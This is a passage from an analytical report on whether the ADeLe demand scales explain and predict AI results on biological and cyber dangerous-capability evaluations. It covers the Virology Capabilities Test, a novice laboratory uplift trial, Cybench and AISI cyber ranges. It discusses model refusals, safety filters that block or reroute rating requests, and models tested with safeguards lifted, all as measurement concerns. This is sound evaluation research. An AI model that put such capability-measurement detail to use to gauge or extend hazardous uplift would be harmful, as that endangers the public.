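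The simplest alternative was to have GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Two others came from existing taxonomies. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, sorts learning goals into six types, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument. Miller and Tang's covers six uses of language models, such as summarising and technical help. In its results for these alternatives, the supplement seems to have swapped the labels "unseen tasks" and "unseen benchmarks". The table has them switched back, based on the results for the full set that the supplement quotes alongside.

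| Information the forest receives | In distribution | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and unguessability | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The same without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The same 19 inputs merged into 11 | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most informative inputs | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
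| One generic difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Bloom's taxonomy and generic difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Miller and Tang's taxonomy and generic difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability predict a good deal by themselves. But adding the cognitive and knowledge scales raises the AUROC by about 0.10 in all three tests, while removing the other three inputs from the full set lowers it by less than 0.02. So the cognitive and knowledge scales contain nearly all the useful information in the other three inputs, and much more. The number of scales alone doesn't explain this, because each of the two taxonomies describes a question in six ways and still does worse than one plain difficulty rating.

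The difficulty rating is the strongest alternative to the full set of scales. On unseen benchmarks it reaches 0.699, about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing, and it takes one short prompt per question instead of 18 long ones. The full set is clearly better calibrated, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09. For o1, though, the difference in AUROC is small, at 0.71 against 0.67. Anyone who rates a hazardous test suite on all 18 scales should also collect this simple rating, because without it they can't tell how much the extra work has added.

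Prediction also doesn't seem to require 18 separate scales. Six inputs do almost as well on unseen benchmarks: calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, formal sciences, conceptualisation, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. The version with 11 inputs replaces the five knowledge levels with the highest of them. It predicts almost as well on unseen benchmarks, so information about whether a question concerns biology or law hardly improves the forest's predictions. This may be because the 15 models are general-purpose and have broadly similar gaps in most fields. The same merger could make predictions much worse for a model with specialised training in biology.

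Zhou and colleagues warn against dropping scales on this evidence because the most informative scales differ between model families. Knowledge of the natural sciences ranks fourth for DeepSeek's models but isn't in the top ten for OpenAI's or Meta's. A scale that adds little on exam questions could also matter more on a laboratory task. This is a reasonable argument for keeping all the scales for now, but only results from laboratory tasks could confirm it.

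### Explaining results

The separate scales may help to explain a result even where they add little to a forecast. Zhou and colleagues used them to examine 12 benchmarks that other researchers had cited as evidence about whether language models can reason. One is GPQA, a set of expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its questions rate high for knowledge but only moderate for reasoning, and the harder "Diamond" subset requires more knowledge but not more reasoning. A high GPQA score therefore mainly shows that a model knows a lot of science, although companies often cite it as evidence of reasoning.

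The profiles can also help explain sudden drops in performance. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, DeepSeek's 14B model solved 61.8% of the easy problems and 13.3% of the hard ones. The easy problems mostly rate 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, while the hard ones more often rate 4. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model's success rate falls most steeply in this range.

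The ability profiles fit what researchers would expect from the models' designs. In the main study by Zhou and colleagues, larger models scored higher on knowledge, and reasoning models scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning. Reasoning models also scored higher on modelling other minds, though this result depends on only about 300 questions.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after they knew the results. With 18 scales, some difference in demands will usually match a difference in scores. Predicting a drop from the profiles alone, before running the model, would be more convincing.

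### Correlated scales and a low ceiling

An explanation also has to identify the right demand, which is difficult if several demands rise together. In the battery, conceptualisation correlates above 0.8 with two other scales. Zhou and colleagues rightly point out that the correlations depend on which benchmarks they chose, and that even at 0.8 some questions can be high on one scale and at 0 on the other. However, such questions are rare in this battery.

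Zhou and colleagues looked at the questions on which each scale was dominant and checked whether success became rarer as the level rose. It did for 17 scales but not for spatio-physical reasoning. They attribute this exception to the benchmarks, which contain few questions that depend on spatio-physical reasoning. The scale may be sound, but these results provide no evidence that it works as intended.

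The number of questions at the top level also varies widely between scales. GPT-4o gave a 5 to 1,390 questions for knowledge of the applied sciences, but to only 48 for volume, 23 for identifying relevant information and 13 for mind modelling. The battery is therefore a much better test of what a strong model knows than of whether it can manage a very long job.

Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales without changing the existing levels. Annotators would first use the current rubric, then re-rate anything at 5+ with a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. They suggest filling the new levels with questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely difficult academic questions.

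### Later work with newer models

The newest of the 15 models came out around the start of 2025, so the main results are old for this field. Some later work covers newer models. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's analysis, for example, some models had already passed the top level.

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses the scales to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small sample of its questions. GPT-4o first rates every question on the 16 cognitive and knowledge scales. An algorithm then groups questions with similar profiles and selects one from each group, weighted by the group's size. The final estimate combines the model's weighted average score on the selected questions with success curves fitted to the same results.

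A sample of about 72 questions from a collection of six benchmarks with 28,659 questions gave an average error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. A rival method based on item response theory gave 3.5 but needed the past results of 300 models. The advantage over random sampling disappeared as the samples grew, and at 2% of the questions both had an error of 1.4 points.

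Bean and colleagues also tried the method on Humanity's Last Exam with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, the error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. Many of these questions are too hard for GPT-4o, which rated them, so an annotator's ratings can be useful even when it can't do the task. This is encouraging for hazardous test suites, which are often new, expensive to run and beyond the annotator's abilities. But the method estimates an overall score and doesn't predict which questions a model will pass. Its results on single benchmarks were also mixed, and Bean and colleagues think the profiles may be less useful when all questions come from one field, as they do in most hazardous test suites.

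Prunty, Tešić and colleagues applied the approach to office and factory work in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, for capabilities such as working memory and planning, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, use them to rate more than 19,000 benchmark questions. Because the rubrics were their own, the study tests the method but not the DeLeAn scales.

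The two annotators agreed less than one might expect from the original study's index. On two scales, attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), their ratings had almost no correlation, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, although the annotators were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. When most questions are close to the same level, raters can be within one level of each other and still disagree about which questions are more demanding.

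The 16 remaining scales were also too closely correlated to separate, so Prunty and colleagues merged them into eight. No question reached level 5 on any of the eight, and few reached level 4. This is partly due to the merging, because each level is now a rounded average over two annotators and often several scales, so lower ratings on some scales can bring down a 5 on another.

A more basic difficulty is that some demands occur in nearly every question. All the questions require language, for example, and 97% require it at level 1 or 2. Results on such questions are weak evidence of how an AI system would cope with a level 4 demand. Prunty and colleagues therefore doubted whether their statistical model could recover the abilities correctly. They tested it on simulated test-takers with known abilities and report that this validated the approach. But if the simulated test-takers pass and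 fail as the statistical model assumes, the test can't show whether real AI systems do the same.

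## Do the scales capture what makes biological tasks hard?

Biological evaluations range from multiple-choice questions to weeks of work in a real laboratory. Zhou and colleagues developed their scales on written questions, so the scales should suit a knowledge test better than a laboratory trial.

### From multiple choice to the laboratory bench

In the simplest tests, the model picks one answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, also uses questions where the model must select every correct answer, and open questions that a grader marks against a rubric. Its best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to TakeOverBench's results page *Biological weapons development*, each VCT question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The answers are hard to find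 through a web search.

LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of tests of biology research skills, includes ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, along with TroubleshootingBench, which tests tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced people have but rarely write down. Other evaluations use longer tasks that are closer to design work. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, testers had an OpenAI model reproduce published AI tools for biology and design proteins. In a human uplift trial, people attempt a task with or without an AI model's help, and researchers compare the results.

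Scores on the written tests have risen quickly. TakeOverBench lists 48% on the VCT for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that scored higher on the VCT than any it had tested before. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any earlier model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts it in the company's High category for biological and chemical risk.

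Several scales should transfer to the written tests. A troubleshooting question is self-contained, like an exam question, and the scales for natural sciences, identifying relevant information, critical thinking and logical reasoning describe work it plausibly requires. Even the spatio-physical reasoning scale has a biological example at its top level, picturing a protein's shape from a written description.

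The scales fit questions with images less well, because the first version of the rubrics covers only text. A model may fail a VCT question because it misreads a photograph of cells. The nearest scale, attention and scan, rates how hard something is to find in a picture, but not how hard it is to interpret.

Select-all questions cause a smaller problem. The unguessability rule counts the listed options, so a question with five statements would score 80. But five statements allow 31 non-empty selections, so a random guess fails about 97% of the time. An evaluator could easily correct this by counting selections instead of statements.

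### The biology and chemistry already in the battery

The ADeLe battery includes 447 biology questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,723 chemistry questions from ChemLLMBench. Zhou and colleagues report that ChemLLMBench has high demands for specialist knowledge. Its mix of demands overlaps so little with that of other benchmarks that they cite it to explain why forecasts get worse on unseen benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has mixed demands at a wide range of levels, but its profile combines 14 subjects, including law and history, so it doesn't show what the biology questions require.

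Natural-science knowledge is one of the better-covered scales, and roughly 3,060 of the questions in which it is the dominant demand are at level 4 or 5. But most of the science in the battery is chemistry. In the list of tasks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2,233 questions are labelled chemistry, 485 physics and 447 biology. A model's natural-science ability score therefore mainly measures how well it does chemistry, and may poorly predict how well it does virology.

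GPT-4o's ratings on this scale agreed with the human consensus at 0.94, among the best results for any scale. But the sample provides little evidence about biology. According to the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, the human raters gave 26 of the 50 questions a 0, meaning the question required no natural-science knowledge. If the 50 were a random sample, only one or two would be expected to come from the biology set.

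### One scale from ecology to virology

The natural-sciences rubric covers fields that have little in common. Its level 4 anchors include population genetics and molecular orbital theory, and its 5+ anchors include string theory. A research question about lichens and one about viruses may both get a 5, even though few people could answer both.

As the merger of the five knowledge scales suggested, this may not matter much for a general-purpose model that knows about as much virology as ecology, but it can matter for a specialised one. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for the life sciences, against the general GPT-5.5 on a set of biological and chemical evaluations. The specialised model did at least as well on all of them except a select-all test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI had expected it to be weaker in virology because it had no specific training in that field. An evaluator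 who knew only that the model's natural-science ability had gone up would have predicted a better virology score. A single scale can't represent that unevenness, though this example covers only one model and one test.

Virology can also fall between two scales, as the fertilisation question did, because medicine belongs to the applied sciences.

Defenders of the method can reply that the rubrics are meant to be extended. The Leverhulme Centre invites other researchers to add levels and dimensions, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of scales can introduce biases, especially in the knowledge domains. The reply is fair, since the method does not require exactly five knowledge scales.

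A useful virology scale would still take a lot of work. The existing knowledge levels follow the school system, but hardly anyone studies virology before university, so nearly every question would be rated 4 or 5. The new levels would have to separate what people learn in a first course, during a doctorate and over ten years of running a laboratory. Each level would need example tasks, and if the rubric is public, these would have to be harmless, perhaps about the viruses that cause striped tulips. A level needs 100 questions to get full weight in an ability estimate, so five levels would take 500 virology questions, more than all the biology questions now in the battery. Some of these would have to be hard in virology but easy in everything else, or the new scale would be closely correlated with the old one. The new scale would also have to improve forecasts for a model like GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

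### Secret questions and the atypicality scale

The atypicality scale has a different problem, because it depends on what is publicly available. In the rubric by Zhou and colleagues, "What is 2 + 2?" gets a 0 because the same question and answer are widely available. A task with no close analogue in public sources gets a 5+. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists three biology tests that the organisation keeps private, including the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Questions from these tests have never appeared in public unless somebody leaked them, although many similar ones may have.

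An annotator that sees only the text can't check whether a model saw the question in training. It might give a private question a 2 because the wording resembles a standard troubleshooting exercise, or a 4 to a question that someone posted online last month. GPT-4o and the human raters agreed well on this scale (0.83), but agreement about how unusual a question looks is weak evidence of what a model saw in training. The rubric also keeps anything from a standard test or benchmark below level 5, which leaves it unclear how to rate an item from a private benchmark.

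The test's owner can judge this better. It can record when each question was written and who has seen it, then search a stored copy of web text for similar material. Typing the question into a public search engine would risk leaking it.

### Who can rate a hazardous question?

Safety filters already interfered with rating some ordinary questions, and they are probably a bigger obstacle in biology. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. Rating a question is less dangerous than answering it, but the request contains the same text, so a filter may still block it.

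Newer filters can also change which model does the rating. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 passes flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps, while the company's API blocks them by default. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that an August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by roughly 85%, but that Fable 5.1 still passes on requests in a dual-use category that includes virology. Both blocks and fallbacks make the demand profile less reliable, because blocks leave some questions unrated, probably among the most hazardous, and fallbacks leave some rated by a different model from the rest.

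Refusals also distort ability profiles. If an evaluator counts refusals as failures, a model that refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the others right scores 28%, and seems to know much less biology than it does. SecureBio therefore corrects scores for refusals before comparing them.

An annotator without filters might still misjudge questions that it can't answer. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's disagreements with the human ratings correlated with its failures on the same questions. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, but it was 0.27 for natural sciences and 0.38 for applied sciences, the two scales that a virology question would use most. With 18 scales and about 50 questions per scale, a few correlations of this size could be chance. They are also what one would expect if GPT-4o rated knowledge questions less accurately when it lacked the knowledge.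 Repeating the check with a few hundred specialist questions could settle which explanation is right.

Some evaluators already have the access they would need. Anthropic offers a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters while SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators could use an open model on an offline computer to rate questions that must stay on site, since DeepSeek-V3 came close to GPT-4o as an annotator on ordinary questions.

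Experts with security clearance could then check a sample. At the original human raters' speed, each expert would need 9 to 18 hours to rate 50 questions on all 18 scales, or 36 to 72 hours to rate all 200 questions of the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The experts should follow the original raters' procedure and also rate some ordinary ADeLe questions, to show whether they use the levels in the same way. The test's owner could publish the levels but keep the written reasoning secret, because an explanation of why a question is hard may reveal much of its content.

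### Skills that no scale covers

Written tests can measure some tacit knowledge, because an experienced technician can often explain what a strange result means even if no textbook does. The knowledge scales are a poor fit for it because their levels follow formal education. A technician who left school at 18 may recognise at a glance a spoiled yeast culture that a graduate would miss.

Biological tasks also require tacit skill with the hands and eyes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that the VCT and LAB-Bench don't capture the hands-on skill needed to carry out a protocol. None of the 18 scales covers it either. The spatio-physical reasoning scale covers predicting how objects will behave, not handling them. The volume rubric explicitly assumes that the person already has all the necessary skills, so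 it leaves out the weeks a beginner might spend learning to work cleanly.

A scale for manual skill could set its levels by the hours of practice people typically need before they succeed half the time. A model that only produces text would have no ability on this scale, but a task's level would show how much manual skill a person or robot still has to contribute.

### An eight-week trial with 153 novices

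Hong and colleagues tested whether AI help makes up for a lack of laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little experience access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They randomly assigned 76 participants to have internet access without AI, and 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

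The five tasks together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

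| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (cells, DNA, virus) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference on the core tasks was far from significant (P = 0.76). The cell-growing result narrowly missed significance for all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

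So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models are well over a year old, and newer ones do much better on the written tests. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it can't show how much a 2026 model would help.

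Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Assembling DNA was harder than expected. Participants had to choose the right fragments and chemicals, and the AI models often suggested wrong ones. Existing scales, such as those for natural-science knowledge and identifying relevant information, already cover much of that work. The lack of a scale for manual skill may therefore matter less than it first appears, at least for a beginner with eight weeks to practise. The evidence is limited because participants chose which tasks to attempt and some tasks became available later than others.

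The trial also gives a reason not to rely on expert annotators alone, since people who know a field well may underrate what it demands of a beginner. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and both figures were much too high.

### Whose demands should a profile describe?

When a person and a model work together, the task makes different demands on each. Suppose a beginner runs the basil experiment and sees the unwanted band in the water lane. The table compares illustrative ratings for the written question about this result with those for the work that the model and the beginner would each do in a laboratory.

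| Scale | Model answers the written question | Model advises the beginner by chat | Beginner does the work with this advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the natural sciences | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Volume | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Manual skill (no scale exists) | None | None | Some |

Whoever wrote the question has already noticed the odd band, described it clearly and narrowed the explanations to four. A beginner might send a blurred photograph and not mention the water lane, so the model would have to work out what the beginner did and what they misunderstood. The beginner would then have to judge whether the advice made sense and repeat the experiment with fresh ingredients, which might take an afternoon.

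Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps novices, because experts write the questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

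An evaluator should therefore compare the model's abilities with the demands of giving advice, and assess separately what the person still has to do, because a profile of the whole procedure would mix the two. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a similar separation in experiments, with separate conditions for people alone, the AI alone and people with AI. They measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which gives 0.79 for the core tasks in the novice trial and 1.25 for growing cells. A text-only model can't do the laboratory work alone, but evaluators could still test its advice on its own, for instance by having it answer real questions from novices.

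The choice of person matters even more because Zhou and colleagues define a level by the share of people who can do the task. The internet-only group's results would put growing cells at level 1 and the three core tasks at level 2, although an annotator would probably rate the knowledge involved at 4 or higher. The participants were not a random sample of humanity, but their biggest advantage was probably having 156 hours to look things up, practise and try again. Someone planning to cause harm might have longer, so a profile of the human side should specify who the person is, how much time they have and what help they can get.

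Demand profiles could also help researchers choose safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing both tasks on the same dimensions and measuring how similar they are. They would trust a substitute only after it had predicted results on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. The 18 scales could supply many of the dimensions, but none covers manual skill. A written exercise and a laboratory procedure might therefore have closely matching profiles even if a novice could pass only the exercise.

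## Do the scales capture what makes cyber tasks hard?

Cyber tasks take place entirely on a computer, so it doesn't matter here that the scales leave out manual skill. The bigger problem is that an annotator who reads only the prompt may not see what makes the task hard.

### Puzzles, real software and simulated networks

Many published cyber scores come from capture-the-flag puzzles. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such puzzles from four professional-level competitions. Each puzzle has a description, some starter files and a program that checks the answer. The model runs a command, reads the output and repeats this until it submits a flag or runs out of turns.

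A flag is either right or wrong, but evaluators count passes in different ways. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) allows three submissions per run and averages the results of three runs. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a model ten attempts at each puzzle and counts one success as a pass. A model with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would average 20%, but it would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Since a model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, the puzzle would be well above the model's ability if attempts are averaged and well below it if one success in ten is enough.

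Some recorded failures also have causes other than the difficulty of the task. According to the same report, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy without carrying it out, which may have been a mild form of refusal. Anthropic found that its grader had marked some correct Cybench answers as wrong.

Vulnerability-finding tasks use real software. In CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 such tasks, the model receives a general description of a known weakness in an open-source project and has to reproduce it. Some tests give partial credit. For example, Anthropic's test on an old version of Firefox awards half a point for partial control of the browser and a full point for complete control.

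The longest tasks are simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a 32-step range that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model completed 22 steps on average and reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps shows how far a model got, which a pass rate alone would not show.

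### Two lighthouse puzzles with the same prompt

The prompt of the lighthouse puzzle is just a photograph and a hint, and the scrambled flag is in the file's description field. A much harder puzzle could have the same prompt. In that puzzle, the description field is empty, and the puzzle's author has encrypted the flag and spread it across tiny changes in the pixels' colours. The password is the year carved above the lighthouse door. The table gives plausible ratings for both puzzles, first from the prompt alone and then with the solutions.

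| Scale | Either puzzle, prompt only | Easy puzzle, with solution | Hard puzzle, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the formal sciences | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Volume, including time spent searching | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Unguessability | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An annotator who sees only the prompt has no basis for rating the two puzzles differently, so the ratings can't explain why a model would solve one and fail the other.

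Real puzzles have the same problem. One Cybench prompt names a server and lists eight files without showing their contents. The player has to open the files to learn that one contains a username and password and another has a faulty login check.

Evaluators could also give the annotator the files and the solution. Cybench has a solution script for every puzzle, and extra information of this kind improved difficulty estimates for the coding tasks in *Agent psychometrics*. But a solution can make a puzzle look too easy. Once the annotator knows that the flag is in the description field, finding it seems trivial, although a player might have spent an hour examining the clouds. Records of failed attempts would help the annotator judge how hard the flag is to find.

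The scale for identifying relevant information may also have too few high levels to distinguish between capture-the-flag puzzles. Zhou and colleagues give an escape room with a locked drawer and a cryptic note as a level 4 example, and this is very similar to a capture-the-flag puzzle. Level 5+ covers tasks that leave crucial information about the approach unstated. Puzzle authors nearly always leave such information out on purpose, so an annotator could reasonably give most puzzles a 4 or a 5.

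Cybench could be used to test this scale. Zhang and colleagues broke each puzzle into smaller questions, such as which file contains the login details, and an agent can attempt the puzzle with or without them. The questions indicate where to look but contain little security knowledge, so they should reduce the demand for identifying relevant information much more than the demand for knowledge. An evaluator could rate both versions of each puzzle and check whether pass rates rise most on the puzzles where the first demand falls most.

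### Computer science on a mathematics scale

None of the 18 scales is specific to computer security. The formal-sciences scale covers computer science along with mathematics, logic and statistics. Its level 4 examples include object-oriented programming and linear algebra, and its level 5+ examples include advanced cryptography and homological algebra, a branch of pure mathematics.

Much of what a security specialist knows is practical, such as which settings administrators forget to change, how a particular web server stores passwords, and which tool opens an unusual file. Annotators have to rate this knowledge on the formal-sciences scale because the rubric for the applied-sciences scale, which might seem a better fit, excludes software and data engineering. But this knowledge isn't formal science in the usual sense, and the scale's levels follow school and university courses, even though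 many people learn these things at work or as a hobby.

A model could get a high formal-sciences ability score from mathematics questions and still have little knowledge of web servers. The formal-sciences scale probably suits cryptography puzzles best, because many of them require mathematics. If one scale is enough, a model should do about equally well on cryptography and web puzzles with the same demand profile. This would be easy to check, because Cybench already labels its puzzles by category.

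### Measures that cyber evaluators already use

Cyber evaluators have several measures of difficulty of their own, most of them based on how long people take.

| Measure | How evaluators obtain it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-solve time | They record when the first team in a competition solves the puzzle | It depends on how many teams enter and how good the best one is |
| Median human time | They time participants from opening the puzzle to submitting the flag | People who give up have no solving time |
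| Expert time | They time specialists or ask them for an estimate | Specialists differ in speed, and estimates can be wrong |
| AISI expertise level | They judge how much skill and experience a person would need | There are only four levels |

First-solve times in Cybench, meaning how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle, range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on the puzzles without guidance. No model solved a puzzle with a first-solve time above 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker puzzles succeeded. First-solve time alone therefore separated successes from failures very well, at least for those models.

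*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends this idea by ordering the puzzles by first-solve time and assuming that a model which solves 48% of them solves the easiest 48%. This simplifies a risk estimate, but the puzzles a model solves aren't always the ones people solve fastest. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that Cybench's difficulty labels sometimes don't match AI performance. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) also notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

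Like these times, the volume scale seems to measure how long a task takes, and it applies to any task, but its rubric assumes that the person already has all the necessary information. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, finding the missing information is usually most of the work. A specialist who knows where the lighthouse flag is can get it in under a minute, so a strict reader of the rubric might rate the puzzle 1, while a reader who counts the search might rate it 2 or 3. For a puzzle that took the best team a day, the two readings could lead to ratings several levels apart. Anyone who rates cyber tasks for volume needs to decide whether to count the search.

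AISI bases its expertise levels on experience instead of the time a task takes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, describes 70 tasks. Eighteen suit a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with little security knowledge. Another 25 are for apprentices with roughly one to three years in security, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. These boundaries aren't entirely stable, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives an apprentice less than one year of experience.

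These levels may distinguish hard tasks better than the general knowledge scale does. A data analyst may already have university-level knowledge of computing, which is a 4 for formal sciences. Everything from a specialist's first years to the work of someone with a decade of experience is then rated 5+.

Task length and required expertise also seem to measure different things. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks. In May, AISI reported that the model had completed the six longest tasks in the suite, each at least eight hours long, on every attempt. The later result may come from a newer version of the model. If it doesn't, the longest tasks were not the hardest for this model, and ranking tasks by estimated time alone would have put their difficulty in the wrong order.

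### An hour of whose time?

Human times also depend on which humans evaluators choose. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two capture-the-flag competitions in March 2025. The first had 20 puzzles and 403 registered teams, and four of the seven agents solved 19 puzzles. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 puzzles and 8,129 human teams, and the best agent solved 20 puzzles and came 859th.

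That result is in roughly the top 10% of registered teams, but only the top 21% of teams that solved at least one puzzle. More than half of the registered teams solved none, and some may never have tried, so how good the agent looks depends partly on whether those teams are counted.

Petrov and Volkov then estimated how long people needed for the puzzles that AI agents solved half the time. They used a method from METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI agents can handle, and arrived at about one hour. Their text describes this as an hour for a median participant, but the graph's caption refers to the top 1% of human teams. They also repeated the calculation, counting different shares of the top teams as "experts". The estimate changed with the share, though they report that it stayed within a similar order of magnitude.

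This is reassuring if the aim is to tell minutes from days, but less so for a scale like volume. Each volume level covers a tenfold range, and two estimates of a similar order of magnitude can still fall on different levels. For example, on one puzzle in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took 3 hours on average and experts about 37 minutes. The beginners' time rates a 4 for volume and the experts' a 3, though times also varied widely within each group.

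Volume is at least defined in terms of a competent, experienced person, but the general definition of a demand level refers to random groups from the whole human population, which no competition can supply. Entrants choose to take part, often work in teams, and some play professionally. To turn their results into a level, an evaluator has to estimate how everyone else would have done. Evaluators who publish a level should therefore describe the people whose results they used, how long those people had, whether they worked alone, and how the evaluators treated those who gave up. The order of the tasks is probably more trustworthy than their exact levels, because changing the group of humans may make all the tasks look easier or harder together.

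The competitions also show how much a result can depend on the scaffold. Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, built an agent around Claude Code. It solved 19 of 20 puzzles in the smaller competition but only 5 of 62 in Cyber Apocalypse, where about two thirds of the puzzles required contact with an external machine. Palisade hadn't designed the agent's software for that. Petrov and Volkov also describe a benchmark on which GPT-4o's reported score rose from 40% to 92% after they and two colleagues spent five weeks improving the agent. The model and the puzzles stayed the same, so cyber tasks measure the ability of the model and its scaffold together.

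### Why a solved benchmark can't test a scale

By 2026, the best models had stopped failing on Cybench. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on 35 of the 40 puzzles, leaving out five because of technical constraints. The model solved each of the 35 in all ten trials. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

A demand scale is useful if models fail more often on tasks with higher levels. When a model passes every task, its success rate is 100% at every level, and would be even if someone had assigned the levels at random. An evaluator can't calculate an AUROC, because it compares successes with failures. An ability estimate would depend almost entirely on the artificial failure at level 20.

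AISI has dealt with this partly by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the task length at which they start to fail. With the limit, some failures happen because a model works slowly rather than because it lacks an ability. Those failures would probably make volume look more important than it is.

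Evaluators could instead test the scales on weaker models, which still fail many puzzles. Llama 4 Maverick solved 7 of Cybench's 40 puzzles with ten attempts at each. But seven successes are far too few to separate the effects of 18 scales, and what makes a puzzle hard for an older model may not make it hard for a newer one.

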